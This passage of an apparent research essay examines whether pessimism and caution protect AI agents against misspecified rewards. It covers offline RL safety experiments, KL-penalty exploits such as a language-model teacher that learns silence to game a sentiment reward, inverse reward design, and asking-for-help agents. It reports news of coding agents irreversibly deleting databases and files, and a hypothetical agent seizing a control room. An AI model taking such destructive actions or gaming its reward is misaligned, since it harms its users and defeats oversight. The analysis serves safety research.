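The usual advice to train on broad data does hold when the reward is right. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained offline learners to schedule jobs, with a reward whose total tracks the finishing time exactly. Broad data helped because a conservative learner given narrow data undervalues good actions it has rarely or never seen, as the factory's agent did with the recycling loop.

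Li and colleagues also note that the agent's preference for recorded behaviour can work against people's intentions. If the data reflect racial or gender bias, relabelling them with a fairer reward may not correct the agent, because the preference that leads it to ignore a wrong reward may also lead it to ignore a right one.

The agents succeeded only when they distrusted unrecorded actions and the records left out the harmful behaviour. The imitator in the grid world had the same incomplete records but did not distrust unrecorded actions, and it walked into the lava. The halfcheetah agents did distrust them, but their records did not leave out the harmful behaviour, and they followed the negated reward. Uncertainty about transitions alone would not have been enough, because an agent that knows its reward is always zero has no reason to prefer one action over another, however uncertain it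 is about their effects.

### Removing the unsafe records

If gaps in the data keep an agent safe, designers can try to create those gaps deliberately. Li and colleagues prove that if the data cover only safe states, and at least one safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent visits only safe states with high probability, whatever its reward. The data can come from unsafe behavior, as long as someone deletes the unsafe parts before training. *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, the paper's project page, suggests this approach for settings where collecting unsafe data is expensive, infeasible or unethical.

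They tested the idea on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, where simulated robots push objects, press buttons or drive to goals among hazards. The benchmark records a task reward and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every step with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest with the ordinary task reward. This reward ignores the hazards, so it resembles the factory's score more closely than a negated reward does.

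Under the benchmark, an agent is safe if its normalised cost is at most 1. ATAC was safe on 9 of the 16 datasets and PSPI on 6. For comparison, Li and colleagues picked the best specialised safety algorithm for each dataset. These algorithms had seen all the data, with the costs marked, and were safe on 7. Simple deletion therefore did about as well as the specialised algorithms.

ATAC and PSPI failed most clearly on the four circle datasets, where ATAC's costs ranged from 2.79 to 5.96 and PSPI's from 2.39 to 5.99. Li and colleagues suspect that safe behaviour is hard to learn from these datasets, because the specialised algorithms struggled too. This explains only part of the failure, since the specialised algorithms' costs were much lower (0.69 to 2.53) and one of them met the threshold.

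The successes also fall well short of the corollary. ATAC's best normalised cost, 0.51, is a total cost of about 17 per episode (a normalised cost of 1 is about 34), even though the agent had trained on records with no unsafe steps. Real algorithms have limited data and limited pessimism, and they generalise across the gaps left when someone removes data. A cost budget may be acceptable for a robot that can bump into things and carry on, but one unsafe step may be too many when the harm is irreversible.

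The comparison was preliminary, with three runs per setting, and the researchers chose the settings by looking at the agents' actual costs. Designers can do that only if they can measure the harm.

### What other studies found

Shin, Dragan and Brown had noticed part of the pattern earlier. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), they reported that on many offline benchmarks, agents trained with every reward replaced by zero or a constant performed similarly to agents trained on the true rewards, or better. An earlier preprint, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), had traced this to datasets with only expert behaviour, where many offline algorithms act much like imitators. A zero or constant reward clearly hurt performance in mazes where the recorded agent travelled to random places, as it did on Li and colleagues' more varied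 data.

Researchers who learn rewards from human preferences have since treated this effect as something to control for, because if an agent does well without any reward, its score doesn't measure how good the learned reward is. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used the same zero, random and negated rewards to screen out datasets where the reward hardly matters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trained IQL with a zero reward and with the true reward on every task, as reference points. On most tasks, the zero reward gave the lowest score and the true reward the highest. This fits the halfcheetah results better than the hopper ones, but datasets chosen for studying rewards are likely to be ones where the reward matters.

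The choice of algorithm also mattered in a driving study. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) trained agents to brake for pedestrians who step out from behind obstacles. Zero reward labels hurt IQL and CQL significantly more than BPPO, which starts by imitating the recorded driving. The study suggests that errors from the zero labels compound in IQL and CQL because they compute each value estimate from estimates for later states. BPPO's resilience may come more from starting with imitation than from avoiding unfamiliar states.

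None of these studies examined whether caution prevents serious harm. They support the finding that some offline agents barely respond to their rewards, and that this depends heavily on the data.

### Does the protection survive further training?

Li and colleagues' agents trained only on fixed records. Many systems, including language models, start that way but then continue training on new experience, which could undo the protection by filling the gaps in the records. In the factory, 23 recorded days of bypassing were enough to overcome the penalty, and an agent that is still exploring can generate such days itself.

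In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that caution in the first stage makes the second stage worse. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on pairs of answers, one of which people or other models had preferred. They made three versions, with $\beta$ set to 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. This $\beta$, which is unrelated to Cohen and Hutter's, controls how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. They then trained each version on school mathematics problems, using the average score from three smaller reward models as the proxy reward. The true reward was the share of correct final answers.

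To measure the damage, Sahoo and colleagues divided each reward by its starting value, subtracted the true figure from the proxy figure, and summed the positive gaps over training. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, in order of increasing caution. Average disagreement among the three reward models about the answers also rose with caution, from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09. According to the paper, strong caution makes a model's answers less varied, and further training then reaches flaws in the reward models faster.

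The numbers support this only weakly. With only three settings, damage would rise with each increase in caution one time in six by chance, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs. All the models came from one family, which the researchers acknowledge as a limit. The cautious versions also faced a stronger penalty for drifting during the second stage, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage.

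The measure of damage probably makes the least cautious version look safer than it was. Only positive gaps count as damage, and the gap was negative for most of the training, meaning the true reward had usually grown more than the proxy relative to where each started. For the least cautious version, the gap fell as low as −3 million, probably because that version began with no correct answers and the calculation divided its later accuracy by almost zero.

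The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the measurements well either. Word choice was almost equally varied in all three versions before the second stage, and it became more varied in the most cautious version during that stage. Sahoo and colleagues derive in the appendix that variety should rise with $\beta$, but claim the opposite in the main text. They had also expected the cautious versions' answers to lie further from the reward models' training data, but found them closer.

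The experiment gives a reason not to assume that a cautious first stage will carry over, though it doesn't establish that caution generally backfires. It also provides little evidence about hedging against unknown dynamics, since the caution here consisted of staying close to an earlier model, and there is hardly any uncertainty about the effects of a model's answer to a mathematics problem.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the penalty when the system pursues the proxy. A language model writes several answers to a question, and a reward model scores them. The method then subtracts a penalty from each score, which is larger the more the answer differs from the model's typical answers, and picks the answer with the highest remaining score. This works against answers that score well only because they are strange. But the method assumes that the learned reward is roughly right on typical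 answers, and gives little protection if it isn't.

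## Do irreversible harms happen in states the agent finds unfamiliar?

Li and colleagues' robots behaved well when the harmful behaviour was missing from their data, and badly when it was present. The defence of hedging therefore depends on most irreversible harms lying in states on which the agent has little data. Rohin Shah came close to asserting this when he wrote that avoiding drastic acts in new situations would, in a sense, be enough to prevent existential catastrophe. Showing that most irreversible harms do lie in such states requires evidence about how harms come about, which no theorem about pessimism can provide.

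### Catastrophe as undoing what people have built

Some support for Shah comes from the definition in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, where Marklund and colleagues compare an agent's expected true reward $V$ with the baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ (no agent) and the orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ (events unrelated to people's preferences). For any $\eta$ between 0 and 1, performance is $\eta$-catastrophic if

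$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\emptyset}$$

$\eta$ measures how much of the drop from baseline to orthogonal value the agent has caused. A malicious agent could do far worse than $V^{\perp}$. Marklund and colleagues set that case aside because people usually worry about an agent that pursues something else and does harm as a by-product, much as people clear a rainforest without any hostility toward the animals in it.

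They calculate both values for a 48 by 48 grid with wraparound edges. They pick one cell at random as the best and another as the worst, and the reward at each cell depends on its distance from these two. People have already moved the state close to the best cell, and without an agent they would take another step towards it 80 percent of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the position people have already reached and 3.7 from the further progress they can expect. The orthogonal value is 0, because a path that ignores people's preferences is as likely to pass near the worst cell as near the best. An agent that achieves a value of 7.7 has caused about 1 percent of the drop from the baseline value to the orthogonal value, and one that achieves 3.9 has caused half of it.

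In a grid, this drop hardly looks like a catastrophe, so Marklund and colleagues turn to Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. In a world of a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block, someone could spend years building a city. If the content of every cell became random, the city would be gone. A 12-symbol program can describe this random world, and they argue informally that no program that short could describe a beautiful park or a sophisticated building. Futures that are simple and unrelated to what people want therefore almost certainly contain no city.

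Marklund and colleagues don't ask what data the agent has, but their definition suggests an argument for Shah's view. People could build up these benefits only because nothing ever destroyed all of them. Records of the past therefore contain no example of such a loss, and a world that has lost everything is probably unlike the recent past. Their remark about random behaviour also supports his view. An agent that chose its actions at random in Minecraft would hardly change the world, and would perform only slightly below the baseline. Destroying a city takes sustained, directed work, which a log of ordinary play is unlikely to contain.

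This argument applies to where the agent ends up, but the agent chooses one action at a time. Breaking a block is among the most common actions in any record of Minecraft, because players mine stone and clear ground. An agent could demolish the city with that action alone and predict the result every time. In the grid, the five available moves work the same way everywhere. If the designers' proxy put the best cell fifteen cells from its real position, the agent could predict every step of the walk there, even though the real best cell's contribution to the reward at that distance is about 1 percent of the maximum.

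Even the state after the harm may be familiar to the agent. A long enough record of the Minecraft world begins with the bare ground that the first player found, so an agent that flattens the city returns the world to something like a state in that record.

### Ordinary acts with permanent results

Some irreversible harms result entirely from steps that nobody at the time would have found strange. Hunters in North America killed passenger pigeons by the million in the nineteenth century, and the last known bird died at the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914. People had long known what happens when someone shoots a pigeon, but together the shots destroyed the species, much as the factory's bypass days could destroy its river.

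Other harms take a single step. Deletion is a routine command in software work, and it usually does what its user expects. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, 2026). Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, destroyed a working database that it mistook for a test copy, and backups recovered only part of the data (Antipov, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, 2026; the title quotes the model's message that the database was gone and that it was to blame). The same model wiped a developer's home directory during a routine backup because it mistook the directory for a temporary copy (Tom's Hardware, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*). In what may be the largest loss of work, an agent with access to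 a production server erased a finished season of a TV show (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

In the two Claude Opus 5 cases, the model was wrong about what it was deleting, and there is no sign that it misunderstood deletion. In another accident, which fits the defenders' view better, an agent deleted 48,000 files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* identifies the agent as Claude Code and reports that the deletion allegedly took 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the loss to junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to other places on the disk, so careless deletion can remove files there. The agent apparently didn't foresee this effect, and an agent that had considered several possible outcomes of the command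 could have stopped to check.

Nothing in these reports suggests that the agents were pursuing a misspecified objective. They seem to have been mistaken about facts, which is the kind of error hedging is meant to help with. A pessimistic agent would probably have asked before deleting the database if it still considered it plausible that the database was real. But it could have excluded that possibility as too unlikely. Suppose that before each clean-up, an agent gives a weight of 0.995 to a model in which the database is a test copy and 0.005 to a model in which it is real. If Cohen and Hutter's $\beta$ is 0.99, the first model's weight alone exceeds that threshold, so the agent ignores the second model and deletes the database. If the weights are accurate and the errors independent, an agent that does this 1,000 times has a 99.3 percent chance of destroying at least one real database.

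We can't tell from news stories how often irreversible harm begins with an unfamiliar act, because editors favor sudden, embarrassing accidents over damage that builds up over years. It is also hard to tell whether a given accident came from conditions nobody foresaw or from a system that people set up badly. Antipov blames the loss on the model confusing two environments, but also presents it as a lesson in the danger of unrestricted access, which a human had granted. Still, the cases show that irreversible harm doesn't always begin with an unfamiliar act.

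### When is the thousandth discharge something new?

Whether a state is unfamiliar to an agent depends on what the agent includes in its description of that state. A hunter who counted only his shots would have found 1890 much like 1850, while one who counted passenger pigeons would have found it unlike any earlier year.

The same is true of the factory's thousandth discharge. In a Markov model of the pumps and valves, it starts in the same state as the tenth. But in Cohen and Hutter's histories, "the number of discharges reaches 1,000" is an event that has never happened before. They use histories because, in an environment that changes over time, an agent that once saw its mentor take an action in some state can't conclude that the action is still safe there.

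Every history is new, so the thousandth day of filtering is as unprecedented as the thousandth discharge. Cohen and Hutter's agent gives more weight to events with short descriptions, but that doesn't separate the harmful total from the harmless one, since their descriptions differ by about a word. If $\beta$ is high enough to stop the agent at the thousandth discharge, it is probably high enough to stop it at the thousandth day of filtering too. The agent would then call the mentor for both, and at many other round-number totals.

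Designers could improve the state description instead. If it included a fish count, discharges would eventually push the count outside its recorded range, while filtering would not. Adding this measurement is easier than writing a correct reward, because designers can count the fish without deciding how many fish a day's output is worth. They could also measure everything they can think of, hoping to catch harms that nobody has considered.

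But more measurements also bring more false alarms. Suppose the agent tracks 100 independent readings, each with a 99 percent chance of staying within its usual range on a harmless day. On about 63 percent of harmless days, at least one reading will leave its range, and the agent will find something unfamiliar although nothing is wrong. With 1,000 readings, only about one harmless day in 23,000 would look familiar. To get any work done, the agent has to ignore some departures from the usual, and someone has to choose which ones are safe to ignore.

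### Measuring unfamiliarity by distance

One way to make this choice precise is to define a distance between states. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, treat a state as unfamiliar if it is far from every relevant state that the agent has already asked about. Each state is a list of $n$ numbers. The agent knows a family of policies that includes the mentor's, but it doesn't know which one is the mentor's. At each step it does the following:

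1. It guesses what the mentor would do, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. It looks up the stored states in which the mentor chose that same action, and finds the nearest.
3. If the nearest one is within a distance $\varepsilon$, the agent acts on its guess.
4. Otherwise it asks for help, takes the mentor's action, and stores the state with the answer.

The agent also asks at random from time to time, so that its guesses improve.

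The method relies on an assumption called *local generalisation*. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's choice there. The assumption is that for some constant $L$ and any two states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\left|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

In other words, when the agent is in $s$, borrowing the mentor's answer for a nearby state $s'$ can't be much more dangerous than using the right answer for $s$. With $L = 0.1$ and two states 0.01 apart, borrowing adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

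Whether the assumption is true depends on how states are encoded as numbers. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, an X-ray shows a spot that may be cancer. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm normally carry similar risks. But if the risk jumped for any spot over 3 mm, an encoding based on size alone would put two very different cases next to each other, while a better encoding would place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding, because it only uses the distance to the nearest stored state. But those distances still have to reflect danger, so the distance measure has to include a judgement about which differences matter.

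Given these assumptions, the agent provably avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor. As the number of steps grows, the agent's total extra risk goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help. This is because the agent seldom guesses wrongly, and each wrong guess adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. The result also extends to reward in Markov decision processes with irreversible mistakes, where the agent's average reward approaches that of a mentor who started in the same state.

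The agent in these theorems never observes a reward. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so the result about reward holds for any bounded reward function on the states and actions, including a true reward that nobody has managed to write down. The agent has no proxy to maximise, so the problem of a wrong proxy does not arise.

As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, the protection then depends on a mentor who pays attention to the river. Even such a mentor may not be enough if the agent's description leaves the river out, because the mentor may give different answers on two days that look identical to the agent. The theorems don't cover this case, because they assume the mentor's choice depends only on the state the agent observes.

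Being near a known state doesn't guarantee safety if the mentor's policy is too complex to learn. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that unless the policy's complexity is limited, any agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. In each, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in the next.

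For example, with $L = 1$ and 10,000 sections, a wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe. An agent that takes a million steps and asks the mentor 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored, and guesses wrongly in about half of them. These small risks accumulate, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe to the end is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would have been safe throughout.

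The safe version also needs a lot of help when states have many dimensions. In the 2025 result, the number of questions grows with the number of steps $T$ roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions if each state is one number and about 530,000 if it is ten. A description of a factory and its river would surely need more than ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest starting the agent with a set of existing records. They also point out that their agent must compute distances perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has built one.

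### Does the protection last?

A state that is unfamiliar to the agent may become familiar over time. The factory's agent would not use the bypass until it had records of 23 bypass days. An agent that generalises well may not need any records of the action itself before taking it.

Cohen and Hutter expect a 99 percent pessimist to use patterns in which it is more than 99 percent confident, and such patterns can cover actions that nobody has tried. Suppose the factory has tested one solvent after another, and none has affected the pumps. The agent compares a model in which solvents of this type never affect the pumps with one in which each new solvent has a 10 percent chance of doing so. If the models start with equal weight, the second falls below 1 percent after 44 harmless solvents. The agent then trusts the 45th solvent not to affect the pumps. If the proxy depends only on the pumps and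 the price, the agent has no reason to hesitate, whatever the solvent does to the river.

A higher $\beta$ delays this, but each extra nine adds only about 22 solvents, because the evidence against the second model grows exponentially. The agent drops the second model after 66 solvents at $\beta = 0.999$ and after 182 at $\beta = 0.999999995$, the very high value from the earlier safety calculation.

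Cohen and Hutter prove more generally that, with probability 1, all the models the agent still considers eventually predict correctly what will happen if it carries on as it is. Their safety theorem still holds because the hypothesis that protects the agent can't be tested in advance. "Reward stops forever after the first use of the 45th solvent" fits all the evidence until someone uses that solvent, so no other data can rule it out. An agent with a high enough $\beta$ would therefore still refuse to use the solvent.

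But hypotheses of this form also stop the agent from doing ordinary things, such as taking a ferry on a Tuesday. Designers who want a useful agent therefore have good reason to lower $\beta$ or exclude these hypotheses. If they do, the agent's caution depends on hypotheses that ordinary evidence can refute, so the protection is weakest for agents with a lot of data and good generalisation, which are also the agents that could do the most damage with a wrong objective.

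One benefit of better predictions is that a capable agent may foresee that a solvent will kill the fish and could then warn its operators. But a proxy objective that ignores the river gives it no reason to do so.

### Staying close to a learned imitator

Designers can also restrain an agent by keeping it close to behaviour they trust. Developers of language models commonly do this by taking a base model that has learned to predict human text, training it on a reward, and penalising it for moving too far from the base model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that this may not restrain a more advanced agent, for a reason related to unfamiliar situations.

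Developers usually measure the agent's distance from the base model with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two give to the agent's actions. If the agent always does something that the base model would do one time in 22,000, the divergence is about 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

An agent can stay close to the base model without staying close to the people that model imitates. Suppose a human operator would never seize the control room, but an imitator with limited data gives this a probability of 1 percent. An agent that matches the imitator, and so seizes the control room 1 percent of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the human.

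The problem gets worse after something unprecedented happens, because a careful imitator can't be sure how people would react. One of its models of the human may predict normal behaviour until the event and whatever maximises reward afterwards. That model fits the records as well as the sensible one does, so it keeps a fixed share of the imitator's belief. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the model's weight is about a millionth of the sensible one's. The agent can act as this model predicts, with a penalty of about 14 nats for the unlikely switch. After that, the imitator comes to expect the new behaviour, so the agent incurs very little further penalty.

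Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about this for an ideal Bayesian imitator. After an unprecedented event, there is always a policy that earns almost the maximum reward while its total divergence from the imitator stays below a limit. That limit depends on the length of the code needed to describe the event, the reward function and the target score. It doesn't depend on how long the agent runs, or directly on the amount of training data.

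Cohen and Hutter's pessimist planned for the worst case, so a very similar hypothesis kept it safe. The imitator instead averages over its hypotheses, so a strange one makes strange behaviour slightly more likely, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit that.

More human demonstrations make simple unprecedented events rarer, but only slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so simple new events keep happening however long the record is. They compare this to self-driving car development, where developers have enormous datasets and still encounter new road conditions all the time.

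They also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy of the model played the student. A classifier rewarded the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1, for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The agent had a divergence budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral (0.5). The first few silences used much of the agent's budget. After those, the base model assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. The agent also removed blank lines to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it did the same with moderate success.

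Another model, GPT-3.5, then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the unmodified teacher better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7 percent of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7 percent. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing in response to a student. If they are right, even the 10-nat agent was further from human teachers than its budget suggests.

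This confirms the mechanism on a small scale. Each budget had only three runs, after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run that had learned less, and a silent teacher is hardly a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure. The experiment also didn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, and silence is simple whether or not it earns the most reward.

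The proposed solution is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps several plausible models of the mentor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three models assign 2 percent, 0.1 percent and zero to seizing the control room, the imitator gives it zero. An agent with a finite divergence from this imitator can then never seize the control room. The action probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with probability equal to the remainder. If the imitator's models include the true model of the mentor, an agent within a given divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the mentor.

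The agent may need help for a long time. The cube of its probability of asking, summed over all steps, is known to be finite. A probability that falls as $t^{-0.4}$ would satisfy this, yet after a million steps the agent would still ask for help about 0.4 percent of the time. A more serious obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator in practice. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of models might be a first step, but they are reluctant to rely on such a collection where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

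If someone did build it, this kind of limit would handle accumulating harm better than a novelty penalty does. Suppose the factory's mentor opens the bypass at random on 1 percent of days. Each time the agent decides to open it on a particular day, it uses about 4.6 nats, however many bypass days are already on record. With a lifetime limit of 20 nats, it could do this on only four days. Alternatively, it could open the bypass at random on 2 percent of days, twice the mentor's rate, for about 14 years. But the limit would be just as tight for a change that helped the river.

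## What does caution about the objective itself add?

Besides doubting its reward signal, an agent can treat the score itself as a guess about what people want. It could then get a high score and still consider it plausible that the designers forgot something.

### Reading the proxy as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose *inverse reward design*, in which their grass-and-dirt robot treats its written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants and considers where the engineer expected to use it. The method assumes that written rewards tend to work well in the training environment. If the same behaviour there would be equally good under two possible true rewards, the robot can't tell from the written reward which one the engineer had in mind.

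The reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of squares of each terrain. Let $w$ be a possible set of true weights, and let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature counts of a robot that follows the proxy in the training environment. The robot's belief in $w$ is then

$$P(w \mid \text{proxy, training environment}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(k\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

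$P(w)$ is the prior, and $k$ measures how good the robot thinks the designer is at writing rewards. At $k = 0$ the proxy carries no information. $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written, so a set of weights doesn't become more probable just because it gives all behaviour a high reward. Calculating $Z(w)$ exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues estimate it from a sample of proxies or replace it with a sum over routes. With the second method, the robot in effect works out what the proxy would make it do in the training environment and treats the result as $k$ demonstrations by an expert.

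If the training environment has no lava, the lava count is zero in $\tilde\phi$ and for every other proxy in $Z(w)$, so the lava weight has no effect on the fraction. Provided the prior treats the terrains independently, the robot learns nothing about the value of lava from the proxy, even if the proxy gives lava a weight of zero.

### Why uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot off the lava

Suppose the direct route to the target has five squares, one of them lava, and a detour has nine squares of dirt. The robot loses 1 point for each square, and it thinks that lava might also be worth +10, 0 or −10, with equal probability. The expected value of the direct route is −5, compared with −9 for the detour, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava, just as it would if it were certain that lava was worth 0. A robot that plans for the worst case values the direct route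 at −15 and takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward always has this effect, because it is equivalent to planning with the average weights. Their robot instead draws a sample of plausible weights and picks the route with the best worst case. It did substantially better when it took the worst weights separately at each step than when it used one set for the whole route. They suggest this is because a single set would need pessimistic weights for every terrain, and a small sample may not contain such a set.

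There are also intermediate degrees of caution. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, study language models trained on human feedback, where the reward for an answer is uncertain. They replace the uncertain reward $r$ with

$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right]$$

When $\tau$ is very large, this is the average reward, and as $\tau$ approaches zero it becomes the worst case. In between, it is roughly the average minus a penalty for variance. Suppose the factory's agent thinks a day of bypass is worth 2 with probability 0.95 and −8 with probability 0.05. The average is 1.5, so an agent that uses the average prefers bypass to filtering, which is worth 1. With the same beliefs but $\tau = 5$, bypass is worth 0.61, so the agent filters.

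### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on small grid maps they called Lavaland. The true reward was for reaching a target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while the test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. The researchers measured how often a robot that took the proxy literally touched lava, compared with robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning.

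In the simplest of the four versions, the robot had an indicator for each terrain, including lava, but its training maps contained no lava. In the second, it had two sensors that always agreed during training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that takes the proxy literally might rely on the wrong sensor. A robot using inverse reward design treats rewards based on either sensor as equally good explanations of the proxy, so it heads for a target that both sensors identify.

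The other two versions had no lava indicator. Each terrain produced 50 noisy measurements, and the simulated designer did not account for lava. In one version, the designer fitted a reward directly to measurements from the safe terrains. In the other, the designer trained a classifier to recognise those terrains and attached a reward to its output.

Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in the first two versions, and the results were similar when the designer fitted the reward to raw measurements. The classifier version was much harder for every method, including the literal robot, because the classifier could often mistake some lava square for a target. No human designers took part, and the measure counted only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would have got a perfect score.

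*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea without a written proxy. A simulated ground robot learned terrain weights from human demonstrations. If it was too uncertain about a terrain's weight, it used the lowest weight available, and otherwise it used the average. Here too, uncertainty affected the robot's behavior only because a rule turned it into a low weight. The robot avoided dangerous terrain completely in two of three test scenarios.

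### One lava square, two kinds of caution

In Lavaland, nobody had driven on lava before, so a novelty penalty could have worked as well. With the factory's penalty of $5/\sqrt{n}$ and the usual convention for an action with no records, the lava square costs an extra 5 points. The direct route is then worth −10, and the robot takes the detour. (This ignores the small penalties for well-known dirt.)

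Now suppose the manufacturer has driven prototypes over lava 10,000 times to study their grip and heat resistance, so the robot can predict its speed and temperature on lava almost perfectly. The novelty penalty falls to 0.05, so the direct route is worth −5.05 and the robot takes it. Planning for the worst case over transitions gives the same result, since the robot can predict that it will get across. If the lava field is a protected site that the crossing will ruin, neither kind of caution prevents the damage.

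A robot using inverse reward design still takes the detour. It learned from the crossings what happens on lava, but the engineer never tried out the reward there, so the lava weight could still be −10. Caution about the objective can therefore stop an agent even where it understands the dynamics perfectly.

The two kinds of caution also fail in different situations. Inverse reward design alone does not account for uncertainty about dynamics. If the robot is certain of the reward for wet dirt but has never driven on it, it will act on its best guess about whether it can stop, and may slide into a river even though it correctly assigns the river a reward of −100.

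### When the designer has already tested the proxy

Inverse reward design treats the designer's tests as evidence that the proxy is right, which is a problem if the tests included the harmful action and nobody noticed the harm. Suppose the factory's designers tried their reward for a day in a plant with both outlets available, and it led the agent to open the bypass. The agent considers two candidates for the true reward. Bypassing is worth 2 under the first and −8 under the second, while filtering is worth 1 under both. For simplicity, suppose the designers could have written only two proxies, one that leads to bypassing and one that leads to filtering.

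At $k = 1$, designers would write the bypass proxy with probability 0.73 if they wanted the first reward and 0.00012 if they wanted the second. If the two rewards start out equally likely, the second, which protects the river, ends up about 5,900 times less likely than the first. An agent that plans for the worst of 100 weights sampled from its beliefs therefore has less than a 2 percent chance of sampling any that protect the river.

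The result depends heavily on how good the agent assumes the designers are. At $k = 0.1$, the reward that protects the river still has a 36 percent probability, and a worst-case planner would filter. But a low $k$ also makes the agent less confident in everything else it has learned from the proxy, including what the designers got right.

The set of possible rewards must also contain something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work otherwise. They give the example of describing terrain only by its colour, where no simple weighting of red, green and blue is likely to capture what matters. The same problem arises if the factory is described only by its pumps, valves and costs.

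### Doubt that survives familiarity

To correct the bypass, the agent needs evidence from someone who has looked at the river. It won't get this by asking a mentor only in unfamiliar states, because the bypass is familiar. But a few inspections could be enough. Suppose an inspector is 19 times more likely to report that bypassing is harmful if it is than if it isn't. Three independent reports of harm would multiply the odds that it is harmful by 6,859. That would move the odds from 5,900 to 1 against to roughly even, and a worst-case planner would then filter instead of bypassing.

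An inspector who visits on a random 1 percent of days has a 79 percent chance of missing all 23 bypass days in the earlier log. It would be better to inspect actions that the agent plans to use much more often than the operators did.

Adding judges doesn't help if they all overlook the same thing. If three annotators all score a day of bypass at 2, it might be worth 2, or they might all be overrating it by 10. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that, in general, identifying an error shared by all judges requires either evidence beyond their scores or further assumptions. In one of their experiments with language-model judges, averaging four judges reduced the error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent judges would have.

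Gathering enough outside evidence can take a lot of work. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify an upper limit on the error of a panel of judges using 80 mathematics problems with two answers each. The limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would need about 100,000 pairs of answers. Finding a single huge error like the bypass takes far less work than certifying that no error remains.

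### Discounting rewards that people disagree about

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* keeps doubt alive by using disagreement among people. At its standard settings, the agent ranks actions by

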